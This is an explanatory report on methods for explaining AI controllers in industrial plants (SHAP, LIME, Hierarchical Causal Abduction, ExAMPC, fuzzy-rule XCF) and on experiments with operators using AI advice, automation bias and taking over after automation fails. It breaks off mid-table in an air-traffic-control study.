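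SHAP compares the present output with a normal one and divides the difference among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Suppose the greenhouse cooling normally runs at 10% and is now at 40%. If only the temperature had changed, it would run at 15%, and if only the sunlight had changed, at 30%. The temperature adds 5 points if it changes first and 10 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 7.5. The sunlight adds 20 or 25, so its share is 22.5, and the two shares add up to the full 30 points.

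SHAP gives the 25 °C limit no share of the credit, because the limit was also 25 °C in the normal situation. Yet the controller might not have started cooling if the limit had been 30 °C. Engineers can include the sunlight forecast among the inputs, and SHAP may give it most of the credit. But the operator still wouldn't learn which limit the sunlight might have caused the plant to exceed, or when.

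A ranking of inputs can still help an operator find a disturbance. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, trained a neural network to imitate an MPC on a simulated chemical reactor, then applied SHAP to the network. When they changed the feed concentration, SHAP attributed the largest share of the change in coolant temperature to it and none to the feed temperature, which had not changed. The feed concentration kept its share after the reactor had settled, because the coolant had to stay at a new temperature to offset the change. This could show an operator why the coolant temperature had not returned to its old value.

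### How Hierarchical Causal Abduction finds a reason

Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA) looks for the reason for a control action in the optimisation problem that the MPC solves. Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to its likely cause. HCA needs access to the MPC's model, limits and forecasts.

Engineers first draw a map of physical causes, in which each arrow has a sign showing whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. More sunlight raises the temperature, for example, and opening the vents lowers it. Some arrows apply only under certain conditions. Opening the vents lowers the humidity only if the air outside is drier. HCA traces the arrows forward from the weather forecast to find which limits the greenhouse might breach, and backward from a limit to find what is moving the greenhouse towards it. Experts need one to two weeks to draw a map for a new type of plant.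 Software that derived a map from a building's equations found only 45% of the arrows, although 83% of those it drew were correct.

The next step is to find the limits that bind, meaning those that the best plan runs right up against. When an MPC solves its optimisation problem, it also calculates a number for each limit called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) multiplier:

multiplier = reduction in the lowest achievable cost ÷ amount by which the limit is relaxed

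Strictly, this holds for very small changes to the limit, but a simple example works with a whole degree. Suppose each kilowatt-hour of cooling costs €0.10 and lowers the greenhouse's peak temperature by 0.5 °C. Bringing the peak down from 28 to 25 °C takes 6 kWh and costs €0.60. If the limit were 26 °C, 4 kWh would be enough and would cost €0.40:

multiplier = (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ (26 − 25) = €0.20 per °C

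If humidity is forecast to peak at 80% and its limit is 90%, relaxing that limit saves nothing, so the limit's multiplier is zero. The temperature limit is therefore what makes cooling necessary.

Solvers return tiny multipliers instead of exact zeros, so HCA needs a threshold for each limit, between a hundred-millionth and a millionth in the cases that Naagarajan and colleagues calibrated. Multipliers also have different units, such as euros per degree and euros per percentage point of humidity, so the detailed procedure divides each one by its threshold before ranking them. If the problem is convex (mathematically well-behaved), the positive multipliers identify exactly the limits that bind. This isn't guaranteed for the nonlinear models in these tests, so HCA checks the result by other means.

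One check uses an algorithm called PCMCI to search three months of records for links with delays of up to 12 hours, such as the heating responding two hours after the outdoor temperature falls. In this example, HCA then checks whether the outdoor temperature was unusually low two hours earlier. This is fairly weak evidence of why the controller acted, because a badly tuned controller could follow the same pattern.

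In the re-run, which is more direct, HCA removes the suspected limit from the optimisation problem and solves it again. If the controller then chooses a different first move and the new plan breaks the limit, HCA treats that limit as the cause. HCA can also forecast what would happen without the action. In the paper's worked example, the greenhouse is at 21.9 °C at 07:45 and the controller sets the heating to 70%. The forecast for 10:30 is 20.2 °C with heating and 17.5 °C without it.

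HCA tests five reasons in a fixed order and stops at the first that passes. The reasons are that a limit binds, that cheaper alternatives would be infeasible, that the action prevents a future violation, that it saves more than 5% of the cost, and that it matches a past pattern. HCA therefore explains an action that both protects a limit and saves money only as protection. Each type of reason has a preset confidence value, such as 0.95 for a limit that the multipliers and the re-run both support. An operator who saw "95%" on a screen might mistake it for the chance that this particular explanation is right.

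A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, turns the evidence into sentences. Naagarajan and colleagues say it does no causal reasoning, and replacing it with a fixed template hardly changed one measure of how well the causes were ranked. But precision for the top-ranked cause was 71% with the template and 90% with GPT-4o, so the wording seems to affect which cause the reader sees first. An average explanation took 8.3 seconds, and the language model accounted for about 7 of them.

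The wording of an explanation can also affect the operator's decision. In the published example, HCA's explanation is that the heating keeps the greenhouse above a "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C. In the paper's description of the greenhouse, however, the safety limits are 14 and 30 °C, and 18 °C is only the bottom of the comfort range. A grower might accept 17.5 °C for a few hours to save fuel, but would be much more reluctant to do so if they thought 18 °C was a safety limit.

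### How well the explanations matched the reasons

Naagarajan and colleagues tested HCA on a simulated greenhouse, data from a building's heating and cooling system, and the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a test case. Their main measure, answer correctness, runs from 0 to 1 and compares each generated explanation with one prepared by a person. Because it combines similarity of meaning with agreement on the facts, a score of 0.478 does not mean that 48% of the explanations were right.

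| Version | Greenhouse | Building | Simulated chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HCA | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the physical map | 0.302 (−37%) | 0.201 (−49%) | 0.393 (−3%) |
| Without past patterns | 0.324 (−32%) | 0.216 (−45%) | 0.415 (+2%) |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 (−32%) | 0.258 (−35%) | 0.391 (−4%) |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| SHAP | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.308 |

HCA beat LIME and SHAP in all three cases. In the greenhouse, removing any one source of evidence lowered its score by 32% to 37%, and Naagarajan and colleagues conclude from this that every source is essential. On the simulated chemical plant, removing a source made almost no difference, and leaving out past patterns slightly improved the score. A version that used physics alone scored 0.400. An oil refinery or chemical works might therefore want to try a simple version before spending months collecting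 data for the full one.

The greenhouse result for multipliers is also odd. That controller enforces its comfort limits through penalties in its objective function, so those limits have no multipliers to remove. HCA finds the relevant limit by removing each penalty in turn and solving again. Perhaps the version "without multipliers" also lacked these re-runs.

Calibration affected the score much more than any single component did. When Naagarajan and colleagues tuned the multiplier thresholds separately for each system, which takes two to three days, the building's score rose from 0.394 to 0.894 and the chemical plant's from 0.406 to 0.880 on data not used for tuning. Most of the earlier errors therefore apparently came from misjudging which limits were binding. The greenhouse has no comparable calibrated score, so the paper's headline figures of 0.478 and about 0.88 belong to different systems.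 Each plant also needs its own thresholds, because using those tuned for the building lowered the chemical plant's calibrated score by about 20%.

HCA was designed to explain preventive actions, but it also sometimes describes them as reactions to present conditions. The rate of this error reached 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical plant and 15% in the building. Naagarajan and colleagues attribute it to rare events. If a cold snap comes once a month, three months of data contain too few examples to link the forecast with the heating, so the explanation emphasizes current readings instead.

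Seven experts also rated HCA's explanations out of 5, giving 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. Their agreement was low, at 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed more when they compared methods directly. They preferred HCA to LIME 62% of the time when asked which explanation would better support their decisions in a live control room. But the experts were four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists, so their preference is a guess by non-operators about what operators would find useful.

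### Explaining a copy of the controller

Many methods train a second model to imitate the controller and explain that model instead, as in the reactor example. This can work without access to the controller's internal calculations, but the explanation can only be as accurate as the copy. In *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024) warn that copying may lose critical information and propose applying the explanation method directly to the MPC.

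*ExAMPC* (Allamaa, Patrinos and Son, 2025) copies the controller's whole plan, whereas simpler methods copy only the next move. It summarises each planned curve with a few numbers, including its average level and its rate of change. For a simulated racing car whose controller plans seven seconds ahead, 15 numbers replace 350 points. SHAP then ranks the inputs by their influence on the level and, separately, on the rate of change. On the heated tank, this could show an operator that the planned temperature is rising mainly because steam will soon become more expensive, if the price forecast is one of the inputs.

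Allamaa and colleagues could partly check their explanations because they knew how they had tuned the controller. When they raised the weight on speed errors from 3.1 to 20 in a parking system, SHAP showed that speed errors had more influence on the controller's cost. Plant engineers could run the same kind of check on a simulator before showing such explanations to operators.

ExAMPC also predicts when the controller will need longer to calculate a plan. In the racing simulation, the calculation time jumped as the car left a tight corner, and SHAP linked the jump to the car's rotation and heading. Allamaa and colleagues suggest that engineers could redesign the controller, investigate its model or have a fallback controller take over in such corners. In a plant, such predictions could give warning before the MPC misses a calculation, whereas a watchdog timer reacts only afterwards. The researchers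 also tried to produce formulas that engineers could read, but these had about 18 times the squared error of a less readable model. All the tests used simulated cars, so they are weak evidence about a column that takes hours to respond.

The fuzzy-rule framework XCF works with any controller that accepts inputs and returns actions. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, feed it many different situations, record the actions and fit a set of IF-THEN rules to them. "Fuzzy" means that a condition can be partly true. A temperature of 23 °C might count as 40% "high" and 60% "normal", and the output blends the rules accordingly. An invented rule for the greenhouse would be:

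IF temperature is normal AND forecast sunlight is high, THEN cooling is about 40%

XCF can produce a few rules for the controller's behaviour in general or more precise ones for a particular situation. Because small errors in each action can add up, it can also run the controlled system twice, once with the original controller and once with the rules, and adjust the rules until the results agree. On a simulated pendulum, these adjustments cut the error in the pendulum's angle to about a twentieth.

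Yin and colleagues then tested XCF on a small mobile robot that had learned to avoid obstacles by reinforcement learning. Across four layouts, the rules reproduced 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned. LIME's linear formulas reproduced only 24% to 29%, so a LIME explanation here would mostly describe a formula that behaves quite differently from the controller. XCF's rules fail to reproduce at least a fifth of the variation, and an operator can't tell from a rule whether it describes the present action accurately.

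### When there is no optimisation problem to inspect

A controller trained by model-free reinforcement learning maps the plant's condition directly to an action. It doesn't solve an optimisation problem at each step, so there are no multipliers to read and no problem to re-solve with a limit removed. Naagarajan and colleagues leave model-free reinforcement learning and black-box controllers to future work, although the abstract of *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* suggests that the approach extends to learning-based control.

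Engineers can still test what such a controller does. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a learned controller for an industrial compressed-air system. The researchers give it chosen situations, such as different pressures combined with a rising forecast of air use, and record its responses. They also calculate how sensitive its actions are to each input and apply SHAP. An operator could check the recorded responses against experience, much as experts checked BCOOLER's predictions for a second chiller. For example, if the controller runs fewer compressors when forecast demand doubles, something is probably wrong.

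A predictive controller's objectives are harder to recover, but an observer can infer something about them from its choices. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, use inverse optimal control, which works back from a controller's behaviour to the weights it appears to place on accuracy and effort. In the invented reward for the distillation column, a drift of 3 points in the level lowers the reward by 9, and saving 4 tonnes of steam an hour raises it by 4w, where w is the weight on steam. If the software allows the drift to save the steam, an operator can conclude that w is more than 2.25. But the weights would not show that a valve had reached a limit, as Naagarajan and colleagues point out. In their greenhouse test, inverse optimal control scored 0.354, better than LIME but worse than HCA.

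A plant with a simulator can also forecast what will happen with and without a learned controller's action. Comparing the two forecasts shows the action's likely consequences, which may be all the operator needs, but it can't show why the controller chose that action.

The optimiser's design therefore determines much of what anyone can explain. BCOOLER checked each candidate setting against its limits, so its records could show the exact reason for each rejection. Separate limits around a learned controller can provide part of the explanation, for example by recording that the control system reduced the AI's requested valve opening from 80% to 70%. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* goes further by letting the learning system adjust only the numbers in a written operating recipe and in the simple controllers beneath it. Operators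 can then read the recipe, although they may still not know why the software chose a particular number.

Explaining single actions may not be enough to win operators' acceptance. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) points out that a controller can perform well and still lose that acceptance if its overall pattern of operation differs greatly from the familiar rules. This may be why the operators at Yokkaichi were nervous.

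### Accurate, convincing and useful explanations

An explanation is accurate if it gives the real reason the software acted. It is convincing if people believe it, and useful if it helps an operator decide correctly whether to intervene. Answer correctness is meant to measure accuracy, and trust ratings mostly measure how convincing an explanation is. Neither shows whether operators would make better decisions.

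An accurate explanation can still mislead, as BCOOLER's setting of 47 °F shows. An operator who read that this setting would bring the main sensor's reading to exactly its 45 °F limit would probably accept it, even if that sensor was faulty. A more useful explanation would add that the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher, so the operator could check which sensor was right.

HCA's re-run has the same weakness, because it uses the MPC's own model and forecast. If the sunlight forecast is wrong, the re-run will still show that the greenhouse needed cooling. Naagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations could mislead during sensor faults and that operators could come to rely on them too much. Shin and Lee say in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* that nuclear plant operators need extra information so they can judge for themselves even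 when a diagnostic model is wrong.

The re-run also compares the MPC's action with no cooling at all, a choice operators rarely face. An operator who switches off the MPC normally hands the greenhouse to a thermostat, which will start cooling later. The real choice might be between a peak of 25 °C and one of 26 °C, which is much less alarming than the 28 °C reached without cooling. Engineers would have to add the thermostat to the simulation to forecast its behaviour, which would take some extra work.

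For the greenhouse, a useful display might look like this (the entries are invented):

| What the operator needs to know | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Limit at risk | Upper temperature limit, 25 °C |
| Forecast with no cooling | 28 °C at 11:45 |
| What the forecast depends on | Sunlight of 650 W/m², from the 06:00 weather forecast |
| Independent check | Roof sensor reads 300 W/m² |
| Forecast under the thermostat | Peak of 26 °C |
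| Time left to decide | 20 minutes |

The fourth row gives the operator a reason to doubt the controller. If the roof sensor is right, the greenhouse may not need this much cooling, even though the first three rows explain the action accurately. The display also avoids rankings like those from SHAP and LIME. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) say in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* that data scientists can interpret such rankings but factory operators can rarely act on them, and they call for explanations that tell each person what to do. That could go too far for a supervisor of an AI optimiser, because someone who only follows instructions is no longer checking the software.

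Tests of these methods with real plant operators are hard to find. Naagarajan and colleagues leave them to future work. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan say that their SHAP results match operators' understanding of the reactor, but report no test with operators. The "simulated user experiments" for XCF follow an imagined engineer. An experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant did measure how well people performed with AI advice, but people decide whether to act on advice, whereas an MPC has already acted by the time its action is explained. The cybersecurity agencies that advise plants also have doubts about explainable AI.

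A proper test would include cases where the controller is wrong. Suppose operators judge 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong because of a bad sensor or forecast. These invented results show what could happen:

| | Without explanations | With convincing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions that operators override | 20 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Wrong actions that operators accept | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
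| Total mistakes | 28 | 21 |

The explanations reduce total mistakes by a quarter, and operators would probably rate them highly. But they also double the number of wrong actions that operators accept. Whether the explanations are worth using depends on the plant, because overriding a good action in a greenhouse may waste a little energy, while accepting a bad one on a chemical reactor could be dangerous.

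## AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI advice helps people run a plant by recording how 92 people dealt with three simulated faults in a formaldehyde plant. The AI worked in advisory mode, diagnosing faults and recommending settings. Its advice made people much faster at dealing with the two easier faults, but did not measurably change how many people failed at any of the three.

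### Three faults and four kinds of support

The plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. Nitrogen in the methanol tank maintains the pressure and keeps out air, because air and methanol vapour can form a flammable mixture. If the pressure falls too far, the tank can implode. Heat exchangers cool the gas that leaves the reactor.

Each participant dealt with three faults, in separate runs of 15 to 18 minutes:

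| Fault | What happens | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The tank's pressure controller fails | Nitrogen stops flowing while the pump keeps drawing methanol, so the pressure drops | Switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow |
| The main nitrogen supply fails | The pressure drops, and the backup supply starts slowly | Switch to the backup and adjust the methanol pump in the meantime |
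| A temperature controller in the heat-recovery section fails | The reactor may overheat, and alarms flood the screen | Keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by when a field operator should have repaired the cooling |

The participants worked in four groups of 23. The first had a basic alarm system and procedures on paper. The second had alarms filtered to leave out the less critical ones. The third had filtered alarms and could open the procedures on a screen, and the fourth had the same plus the AI's advice.

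The AI used an influence diagram, which is a map of possible causes, decisions and consequences with probabilities attached. It compares actions by their expected value:

expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each cause × value of the action if that is the cause)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tank's pressure reads low, and there is an 80% chance that the nitrogen has failed and a 20% chance that the pressure sensor is faulty. Adding nitrogen scores 10 if the nitrogen has failed and −20 if the sensor is faulty, because the tank's pressure would then be too high. Checking a second gauge first scores 5 either way. The expected score for adding nitrogen is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than 5, so the advice is to check the gauge. If the chance of a nitrogen failure were 90%, adding nitrogen would score 7 and the advice would be to add it. An operator who sees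 only the instruction can't tell how close the decision was.

The diagram also picked out the procedure steps that applied at that moment. Where a step needed an exact setting, a reinforcement learning model calculated it. As a safeguard, the screen showed the exact number only if it fell within the range the diagram recommended, and otherwise showed just the range (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*).

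### What the researchers measured

The reaction time was how long a participant took after the start of the fault to switch the nitrogen valve (or, for the third fault, the cooling water) from automatic to manual. The recovery time ran until the low-pressure alarm cleared. The definition of response time depended on the fault. For the failed nitrogen supply, it was the time taken to switch to the backup. For the reactor, it was roughly how long the participant kept the temperature from spiking, so a longer time was better.

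A run on the tank counted as a success if the pressure was normal or rising at the end and the plant had not shut down. A run on the reactor failed if it set off the highest temperature alarm. Amazu and colleagues also graded overall performance, but for the first two faults they only ranked people by recovery time. They graded the fastest quarter "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the slower half "poor", however well they had done.

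The analysis covered 87 of the 92 participants, with 21 to 23 in each group, and compared each group with the next. The numbers in brackets are p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the added support made no difference:

| Support added | Failed pressure controller | Failed nitrogen supply | Reactor with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered alarms | Fewer alarms (0.033), more of them acknowledged (0.015) | No significant difference | Fewer failures (0.034), longer before the temperature spiked (0.002), less accurate settings (0.008) |
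| On-screen procedures | Faster response (0.029) | Fewer poor performances but also fewer optimal ones (0.045) | Fewer alarms acknowledged (0.005) |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms (all below 0.001) | Faster reaction, response and recovery (all below 0.001), milder consequences (0.004) | More alarms acknowledged (0.018) |

The three comparisons involved 96 tests, so about five would probably have looked significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The paper reports no correction for this. The AI group's faster reactions and recoveries would remain significant even after a strict correction, but the drop in failures with filtered alarms would not. The accuracy results are also weaker than they look, because the researchers filled in six missing values with zero. Accuracy was the squared gap between a participant's setting and the one in the procedure, so zero is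 a perfect score.

Part of the gain in speed with the AI may come from an earlier warning. The AI could announce a fault before any alarm went off, and timing began when the fault occurred. A better alarm might have given the same early warning without any advice on what to do.

### Whether the advice prevented failures

Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models. One was a Bayesian network, which works from the probabilities of different combinations of conditions. The other was logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors into a score:

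probability of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

| Fault | Model | Basic alarms | Filtered alarms | On-screen procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| | Logistic regression | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Nitrogen supply | Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| | Logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reactor | Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
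| | Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the reactor, which group did best depends on the model. In the Bayesian network, it was the second group, which had filtered alarms and paper procedures, and Amazu and colleagues conclude that simple, familiar tools may work better in highly complex situations. In the logistic regression, it was the AI group, probably because the regression seems to treat the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single weight. The direct effect of support can then only rise or fall steadily from one group to the next, so the second group could hardly have come out best.

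The Bayesian network is therefore more believable on this point, but the evidence is limited. Its estimates amount to about 12 successes among 23 people with filtered alarms and six or seven among 21 with AI advice. Amazu and colleagues tested only neighbouring groups, so they report no direct comparison of these two. The data don't show that AI advice made the alarm flood worse, but they also give no good reason to expect it to help.

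One likely reason is that people couldn't keep up with the AI. Abbas and colleagues say that participants had difficulty following the recommended values precisely during the flood. They add that software can act faster than a person in this scenario, and that future recommendations should allow for human delay. The participants also couldn't repair the cooling from the control room, so even perfect advice could only delay the effects of the fault.

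### The behaviour that went with success

In both models, the fault and the number of alarms were the strongest predictors of failure. But the number of alarms is partly a result of failing, since a plant that is getting out of control sets off more of them. In the logistic regression, people who opened more of the screens showing sections of the plant were less likely to fail. Checking these screens may have helped them, or people who were coping may have had more time to check.

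Switching quickly to manual was one of the AI group's clearest advantages, but in both models reaction time had no detectable connection with whether people kept the plant running. Nearly everyone handled the first fault anyway, and switching the cooling water to manual could not solve the third. Faster recovery is still useful because the tank spends less time at low pressure and less air can get in.

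The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of the runs correctly, compared with about 72% for a model that always guessed "success". The network also used totals from the whole run, such as the final number of alarms, so the 89.5% doesn't show how early it could warn of a failure. Abbas and colleagues report that another kind of model predicted failures during the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy, in some cases well in advance. They suggest that software could use such predictions to offer to take over the recovery, with the operator's approval, which would mean that the AI and the operator supervised each other.

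### Workload and awareness

Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants, some with AI advice and some with only the on-screen procedures. These were almost certainly the same people. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, describe one set of records from 92 participants in four groups, and the last two groups match those that Abbas and colleagues compare. Abbas and colleagues cite these records as their own data. The analysis therefore adds new measurements but is not a second experiment that confirms the first. (The numbers don't quite match. Two groups of 23 make 46, and the group sizes that Abbas and colleagues give, 23 and 25, add up to 48.)

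The new measurements included workload and situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the plant, what it means and what will happen next. Participants answered questions about the plant during each run, then rated their workload and awareness afterwards. The AI group scored lower on all of these, so its members found the work easier but seemed to know less about what was going on.

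However, the abstract of the same paper reports increased awareness. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), repeats this in its abstract, but its introduction warns that awareness may fall and that operators may over-rely on the system. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, also report that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system's guidance. The team's results therefore seem to fit a fall in awareness better than a rise, but a fall is not well established. Abbas and colleagues averaged the results across the three faults, which hides any difference between the easy faults and the alarm flood. They also report no significance tests for these differences between the groups.

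The awareness questions were not strictly comparable either. According to *Experiment data*, most participants received them at set times, mainly in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but the AI group received them immediately after particular actions. Someone who has just followed an instruction might find it easier to describe the plant than someone interrupted at a set time, or harder if they followed the instruction without thinking.

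Among the participants as a whole, those who felt more aware controlled the plant better. When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires to their logistic regression, self-rated awareness became the strongest predictor of success, and high workload was associated with failure. But people gave these ratings after the run, and anyone who had just watched the reactor overheat was unlikely to say they had understood the situation well. The regression model didn't select the answers people gave during the run, before they could know the result.

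The AI group scored lower on awareness than the other group but recovered faster from the first two faults. This is possible because good instructions can partly replace understanding. Someone who is told the right nitrogen flow can restore the pressure without knowing why it fell. The lack of understanding matters when the instructions stop or turn out to be wrong.

### Students, short training and advice that was right

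Most participants were chemical engineering master's students, with an average age of 25, and the researchers trained them on the day of the test. Experienced operators might gain less from the advice because they already know the procedures, and they might be better at spotting a bad recommendation. Every participant also knew that something would probably go wrong within minutes, whereas a real operator may wait months for a serious fault. Separate experiments test how people take over after a controller fails during a long quiet period.

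The experiment also could not show how people respond to bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended value as ideal and counted any departure from it as the participant's error. By that measure, an operator who rejected a bad value would score worse than one who entered it.

Checking also looks like a waste of time when the AI's advice is always right. Abbas and colleagues compared a few people in the AI group who used the screens differently. One who checked the AI's advice against the written procedures took longer to recover and had more alarms than another who relied on the AI and its exact values. A comparison of two people proves very little, and the slower participant might have done better in a test that included some bad advice.

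### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice or warnings without checking them enough against other evidence. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the software has not reported it. In the formaldehyde plant, an operator might cut the nitrogen because the AI recommended it, even though the gauge showed the pressure falling. An operator might also ignore a falling pressure reading because the AI's advice panel was empty.

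People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, as the grid study by Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) illustrates. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* tested an early AI tool that recommended how to prevent overloads and voltage problems on a simulated power grid. Its only participant, an expert, worked through seven scenarios with and without the tool.

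The tool often recommended cutting off customers' supply, which grid operators treat as a last resort. The expert solved every scenario without doing so. The tool identified places on the grid by number, but operators know them by name, so interpreting its advice took longer than carrying out a solution. In five of the seven scenarios, the expert's average trust in the tool was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. The expert avoided using the tool in many scenarios.

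This was mostly sensible, but it may have had a downside. In one easy scenario, the expert disturbed the grid less with the tool than without it (491 penalty points versus 568), but took longer (630 seconds versus 417). The expert did this scenario with the tool first, so practice can't explain the better score. Trust in the tool stayed low despite this result.

The expert could recognise the bad advice because it conflicted with years of practice and a written manual. The students lacked that experience, and no bad advice is reported in their study. Neither study covers the most worrying case, in which the advice is nearly always right and the operator has learned to expect that.

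Some invented figures show why this is difficult. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of decisions between two actions and an operator in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 decisions:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 19 |
| AI wrong | 4 | 1 |

The operator and the AI disagree 23 times, and the AI is right in 19 of those cases. An operator who always defers to the AI makes 5 mistakes instead of 20, so deferring is a reasonable habit. But it also means accepting four AI errors that the operator would have caught, and one of those might involve the reactor. To catch those four without wrongly overruling the AI in the other 19 cases, the operator needs more evidence at each disagreement, and an alarm flood may leave no time to find it.

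The evidence that would help depends on what the disagreement is about. Wen, Amin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI*, distinguish conflicts over observation, interpretation and action. Their example is a tank that separates oil from gas. The operator reads the oil level from a glass gauge, while the controller uses a separate pressure-based sensor. With invented readings, the three conflicts might look like this:

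| Conflict | In the separator | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The sensor reads 0.50 m and the gauge 0.62 m | A third instrument |
| Interpretation | Both read 0.62 m, but the software assumes a passing surge and the operator suspects a blocked outlet | The flow through the outlet |
| Action | Both point to a blocked outlet, but the software reduces the inflow and the operator wants to shut down | A rule agreed in advance about who decides |

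Wen and colleagues warn that sensor faults and other ordinary problems can hide a conflict of interpretation. On the separator, an operator might attribute a strange valve movement to a faulty sensor when the software has misinterpreted a correct reading. They also propose a way to calculate the risk of such a conflict, but they tested it only in a simulation where a PID controller stood in for the AI and a simpler controller for the human. The test is therefore weak evidence about how people behave.

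They also assume that humans currently understand new situations better than AI does. This may often be true, but at Three Mile Island the automatic equipment responded correctly to low pressure and the operators misread the water level. A plant therefore shouldn't decide in advance to always trust the operator or always trust the AI when they disagree. Agreement doesn't prove they are right either, because if both rely on the same faulty sensor, they will agree on the wrong answer without any warning.

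The way a tool presents its advice could also reduce automation bias. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advisers to reach a real grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded grid. Operators have to compare the plans to choose one, whereas a single instruction with a blinking button, as in the formaldehyde plant, mainly prompts them to press it. Comparing plans takes longer, so this design would probably suit a grid operator with 15 minutes to act better than someone whose reactor is already overheating.

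## Taking over after automation fails: experiments on attention, skill and practice

Operators who supervise automation get little practice at running the plant themselves, yet they have to run it when the automation fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem, mainly in process plants. The paper predates AI optimisers by decades, but most of it applies to them, especially where people are the only fallback, as they are for the two valves at Yokkaichi.

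### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. According to Bainbridge, the remaining tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

An experienced operator raising the heated tank from 70 to 75 °C by hand makes a few well-judged valve moves, and the temperature climbs smoothly. A beginner opens the valve too far, then closes it too far, and the temperature swings around the target. Judging how far and when to move a valve is a skill that fades without use, so after years of watching a screen, a former expert may control the tank like a beginner. If the temperature starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or their last valve move was wrong. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill than normal running.

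Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

A person taking over also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly from automation doesn't have that time.

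Watching the automation closely would help, but Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If scale builds up inside the tank's steam jacket, the PID controller opens the valve a little further each week and the temperature stays at 70 °C. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the temperature begins to fall.

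Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely step in. The paper draws on other people's studies and has no experiment of its own, so it doesn't show how much or how quickly operators get worse at taking over.

### Slower takeovers with more automation

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay in simulated air traffic control. In the experiment, 204 students had to prevent aircraft from passing too close to each other, which is called a conflict. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would conflict and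 then act.

Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts in total. In both groups, the software missed the same six conflicts while the screen still showed it as active. Students with the higher level of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the missed conflicts, but they did not catch significantly fewer of them, and they raised fewer false alarms.

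The students had practised the task by hand for half an hour just before, so they had little time to forget it. The delay more likely arose because students whose software resolved conflicts for them had less reason to keep checking the aircraft. This is an inference, since Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well the students were following the traffic.

Every three minutes the students also rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the software and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. These ratings predicted whether they would catch a missed conflict better than how fast they would do it:

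| Rating, one point above the student's own average | Odds of catching a missed conflict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
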